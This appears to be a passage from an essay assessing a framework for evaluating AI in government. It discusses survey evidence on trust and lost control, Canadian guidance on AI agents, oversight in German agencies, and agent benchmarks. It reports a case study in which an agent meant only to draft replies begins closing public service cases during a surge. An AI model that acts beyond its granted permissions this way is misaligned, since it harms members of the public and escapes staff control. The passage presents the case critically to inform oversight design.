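An official can use the framework to decide what evidence to ask for, but not to calculate whether to adopt a system. Straub and colleagues state some of this advice, and the rest is a reasonable inference.

| Advice | What Straub and colleagues state | What an official could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Cover all three domains | Researchers and policymakers should assess a system from several perspectives | Don't adopt a system without some evidence from each domain |
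| Fit the methods to the setting | Recommending medication may take more methods than recommending web links | Collect more evidence where mistakes do more harm |
| Base normative tests on local law | Tests of equality, justice and fairness have to rely on the fundamental rights in that jurisdiction's law | Repeat the normative tests when buying a system from abroad, even if the software is identical |

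Basing tests on local law settles some trade-offs. If the law forbids discrimination, an agency can't use better accuracy to justify an unlawful gap between groups. Officials can first rule out the systems that break the law, then compare those that remain. Straub and colleagues don't spell out this order, and they offer no rule for comparing the remaining systems.

A hypothetical example shows what the framework lacks. A council must choose between two lawful programs to screen 10,000 benefit applications. The first wrongly refuses 600 people without giving reasons, so only 5% of them win an appeal. The second wrongly refuses 900 people but gives reasons, so 40% of them win. After appeals, the first program leaves 570 people without benefits they were entitled to, and the second leaves 540.

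A council that compared accuracy alone would buy the first program. Connecting accuracy to explanation, as Straub and colleagues recommend, makes the second look better. But someone still has to decide whether 30 fewer lasting mistakes justify putting at least 330 more people through an appeal. Straub and colleagues don't say how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, who should make the decision, or how to consult the people it affects.

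Governments already have forms that collect some of this evidence, including two standards listed in the companion paper. The UK's algorithmic transparency standard is mainly epistemic, because officials use it to explain a tool to outsiders. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is mainly normative, because officials use it to work out whom a tool may affect. A completed form can cover more than its main purpose, as the GOV.UK record does by including a click rate and a data protection assessment. But an agency can describe a tool candidly without checking whether it treats some groups worse, so a transparency record cannot replace an impact assessment.

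### Trust and control

Trade-offs are harder still when the same change both pleases and worries people. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied this with an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control*. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK through Prolific, an online survey panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one each on tax, welfare benefits and bail.

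For each topic, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. In the first, human officials did the work. In the second, AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. The other three versions described the same benefits, and each added one risk: that AI decisions are hard to understand, that they are hard to challenge, or that the government could come to depend on AI and lose its human expertise.

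Average trust in government rose from 3.21 with human officials to 3.71 with AI described as beneficial. But the average sense of lost control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7. It reached 5.36 when the description added that decisions were hard to challenge, and 5.43 with either of the other risks. Reading about any of the three risks lowered trust below its level with human officials, even though people had also read about the benefits. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

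An agency that surveyed only trust would therefore have judged the beneficial AI a success and missed the loss of control. This supports the advice to look across domains, but the experiment can't show that efficiency itself made people feel less in control, because the first two versions differed both in who did the work and in whether the text emphasised benefits. Separating these effects would require another version in which human officials became more efficient.

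The effects of the risks also need some caution. Nobody read a warning about human officials, who can be hard to understand or challenge as well, so part of the effect may be a reaction to any bad news about government. (Wuttke and colleagues also report that 45.4% of people who read about human officials wanted more AI, and that 45.4% felt a lack of control. This may be a coincidence or an error.)

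Two of the three risks fit the framework easily. Being hard to understand is an epistemic problem, and being hard to challenge is largely a normative one. The third risk, dependency, worried people as much as the other two, but it is mostly about an agency's staff and skills, and the chart has no column for those.

### AI agents

Straub and colleagues wrote mainly about systems that produce a score, a prediction or a recommendation. An AI agent also plans steps and carries them out through other software. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with the example of scheduling a meeting. A simple assistant suggests times, and a person sends the invitations. A more autonomous agent books the meeting itself, and the most autonomous one also watches for changes and reschedules.

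An ordinary accuracy score is less informative when an AI agent acts in several steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes only about 82% of 20-step cases without a mistake (0.99²⁰).

An AI system's permissions also matter. In one Canadian case study, an agent drafts replies to the public and routes their cases to staff. Its designers want it only to draft, but some actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. During a surge in demand, the agent starts closing cases, and some people get incomplete service. These closures would do harm even if every draft were accurate, fair and easy to explain.

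The Canadian guidance is based on two principles for agents. "Bounded autonomy" means strict limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions. "Recoverability" means that staff can stop an agent and return to a safe state. The table below sorts some of the detailed advice by the framework's domains, which the Canadian government doesn't use.

| Domain | Canadian advice |
|---|---|
| Operational | Test with unusual and hostile inputs; restrict what the agent can do; keep an off switch outside the agent |
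| Epistemic | Log actions where the agent can't alter the record; show users what it may do; plan how to explain its decisions |
| Normative | Check whether outcomes differ across groups; get legal advice; name a person who answers for the agent |
| No clear place | Provide enough staff to review its work; watch for staff who treat its suggestions as decisions; pause it if its owner leaves; reassess the risks when its tools or permissions change |

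In the framework's defence, an official could add "permissions" and "reversibility" to the operational column, and most of the Canadian advice would then fit. Widening the operational domain to include staff and their routines would also cover much of the last row.

Even with added concepts, the framework's procedure ends with choosing methods and has no step for returning to the evaluation. Somebody has to keep supervising a system after an official has recorded its reliability in a chart. The missing step was already a weakness for the GOV.UK links, which worked for years and then broke. It matters more for an agent that can take hundreds of actions between two reviews. A simple fix would be to repeat the procedure whenever the agent's tools, data or permissions change, and to make a named person responsible for doing so.

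Many agencies aren't set up to work this way. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility that can veto projects. Project teams consult these units about changes such as a new feature or a new type of data. Once a team has approval, oversight mostly stops. Some officials said that teams scaled back their plans before the units saw them.

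Schmitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement would be overwhelmed because agents would generate far too many events for a separate unit to review. They would give much of the supervision to the departments that use the agents and keep some central oversight. Their interviews are decent evidence of how these six agencies approve projects, but weaker evidence about agents, which the officials discussed largely as a future possibility. All six officials had volunteered from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so they may know more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

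An agency like these could fill in the framework's chart to get approval and never look at it again. It might also give each column to a different unit, which would recreate the isolation that Straub and colleagues criticise in research. Some of the German officials had a better experience with steering teams that brought the specialists into the project, and such a team could fill in the chart together.

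Officials also lack suitable tests for AI agents. Developers usually evaluate agents with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. They looked for benchmarks that had realistic tasks, linked those tasks into a process, covered public-sector work, and reported both cost and fairness. None met all these criteria. Cost appeared in 20.7% of papers and fairness in 1.9%, and only one paper reported both.

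The researchers compared the language model's labels with their own on a sample of 54 papers. Agreement was weak on whether a benchmark followed a process, but the model applied that label too often (to 27% of papers, against 9% for the humans), which would make a complete benchmark easier to find. The model labelled fewer papers as public-sector work than the humans did (15% against 24%), so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. Still, a complete benchmark would have to report both cost and fairness, and the model found only one paper that did. This argument is weakest on fairness, because the human reviewers often disagreed with each other about that label.

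The three domains help show what the criteria leave out. Cost is operational and fairness is normative, but none of the criteria is epistemic. A benchmark could meet all of them without testing whether an official can find out why an agent closed a case. Rystrøm and colleagues present cost and fairness as a starting point, so they would probably accept adding an epistemic criterion.

### Has anyone used it?

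A year after the 2023 framework paper, all six of its authors and two colleagues wrote another paper on government AI, *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024). It doesn't apply the framework, and it cites the framework paper only once, to support a general remark that AI could make government more responsive, efficient and fair.

The researchers studied how much government work AI could take over. They estimated that British central government handles about 965 million transactions with the public each year, across 377 services. About 143 million of these are in the 201 services where officials have to make a decision, such as whether to issue a passport. The researchers read each service's web page, worked out which tasks the government would have to do, and calculated the share that were routine. A service with six routine tasks out of eight would score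 0.75, the threshold for "highly automatable". Services that met this threshold accounted for 84% of the 143 million transactions. Saving one minute on each of the 143 million would free about 1,200 person-years of work annually.

This score belongs to the operational domain, and it measures only potential because the researchers didn't test any AI system on the tasks. The study has no epistemic or normative measure. Two services could both score 1 even if a mistake in one delays a reminder letter and a mistake in the other stops someone's income. Appeals against immigration decisions score low because the tasks are less routine, and the score doesn't account for what the person appealing could lose.

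A minister who used the scores to decide where to automate first would be making the mistake that the framework was supposed to prevent. The researchers could have applied the framework to their data by taking the highest-scoring services and asking, for each one, whether officials could explain a decision and how much harm a wrong one would do. A study of scale doesn't have to measure everything, though, and the researchers stress that they don't expect AI to replace civil servants directly.

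Later researchers have cited the companion paper without building on it. Schmitz and colleagues cite it in a sentence about agencies needing to know what their agents are doing. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) also cites it in passing, but leaves the companion paper's three dimensions out of its review of existing ways to classify AI. Neither team cites the framework paper.

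The typology, from June 2026, has five types of system: rules that people write by hand, learned models that experts can inspect, learned models that experts can't inspect, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, and agents. Rystrøm and colleagues separate types only where a technical difference affects a public value, such as accountability or non-discrimination. They sort systems, whereas the three domains are a way to sort the ideas used to judge systems, which may be why they did not use the earlier work.

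Their findings do support part of the claim that there is a relational problem. They examined 91 highly cited papers on AI in public administration and found that 50 (55%) gave too little detail to identify the type of system under study. They also judged that 41% drew conclusions broader than their evidence allowed. The true rates may be higher, because a second reviewer could remove a criticism of a paper but not add one. None of the papers studied agents. These findings are more relevant than the evidence Straub and colleagues had, because they come from research on government. They show that scholars often leave "AI" vague, but not that this vagueness keeps disciplines apart.

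An official could use the typology and the framework together, because the same concept requires different methods for different systems. To explain a decision made by hand-written rules, an official can trace the rules. A chatbot can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, so the official would also need to test its behaviour. Those tests have to include checking its answers against local law. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on general-purpose models, wrongly told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.
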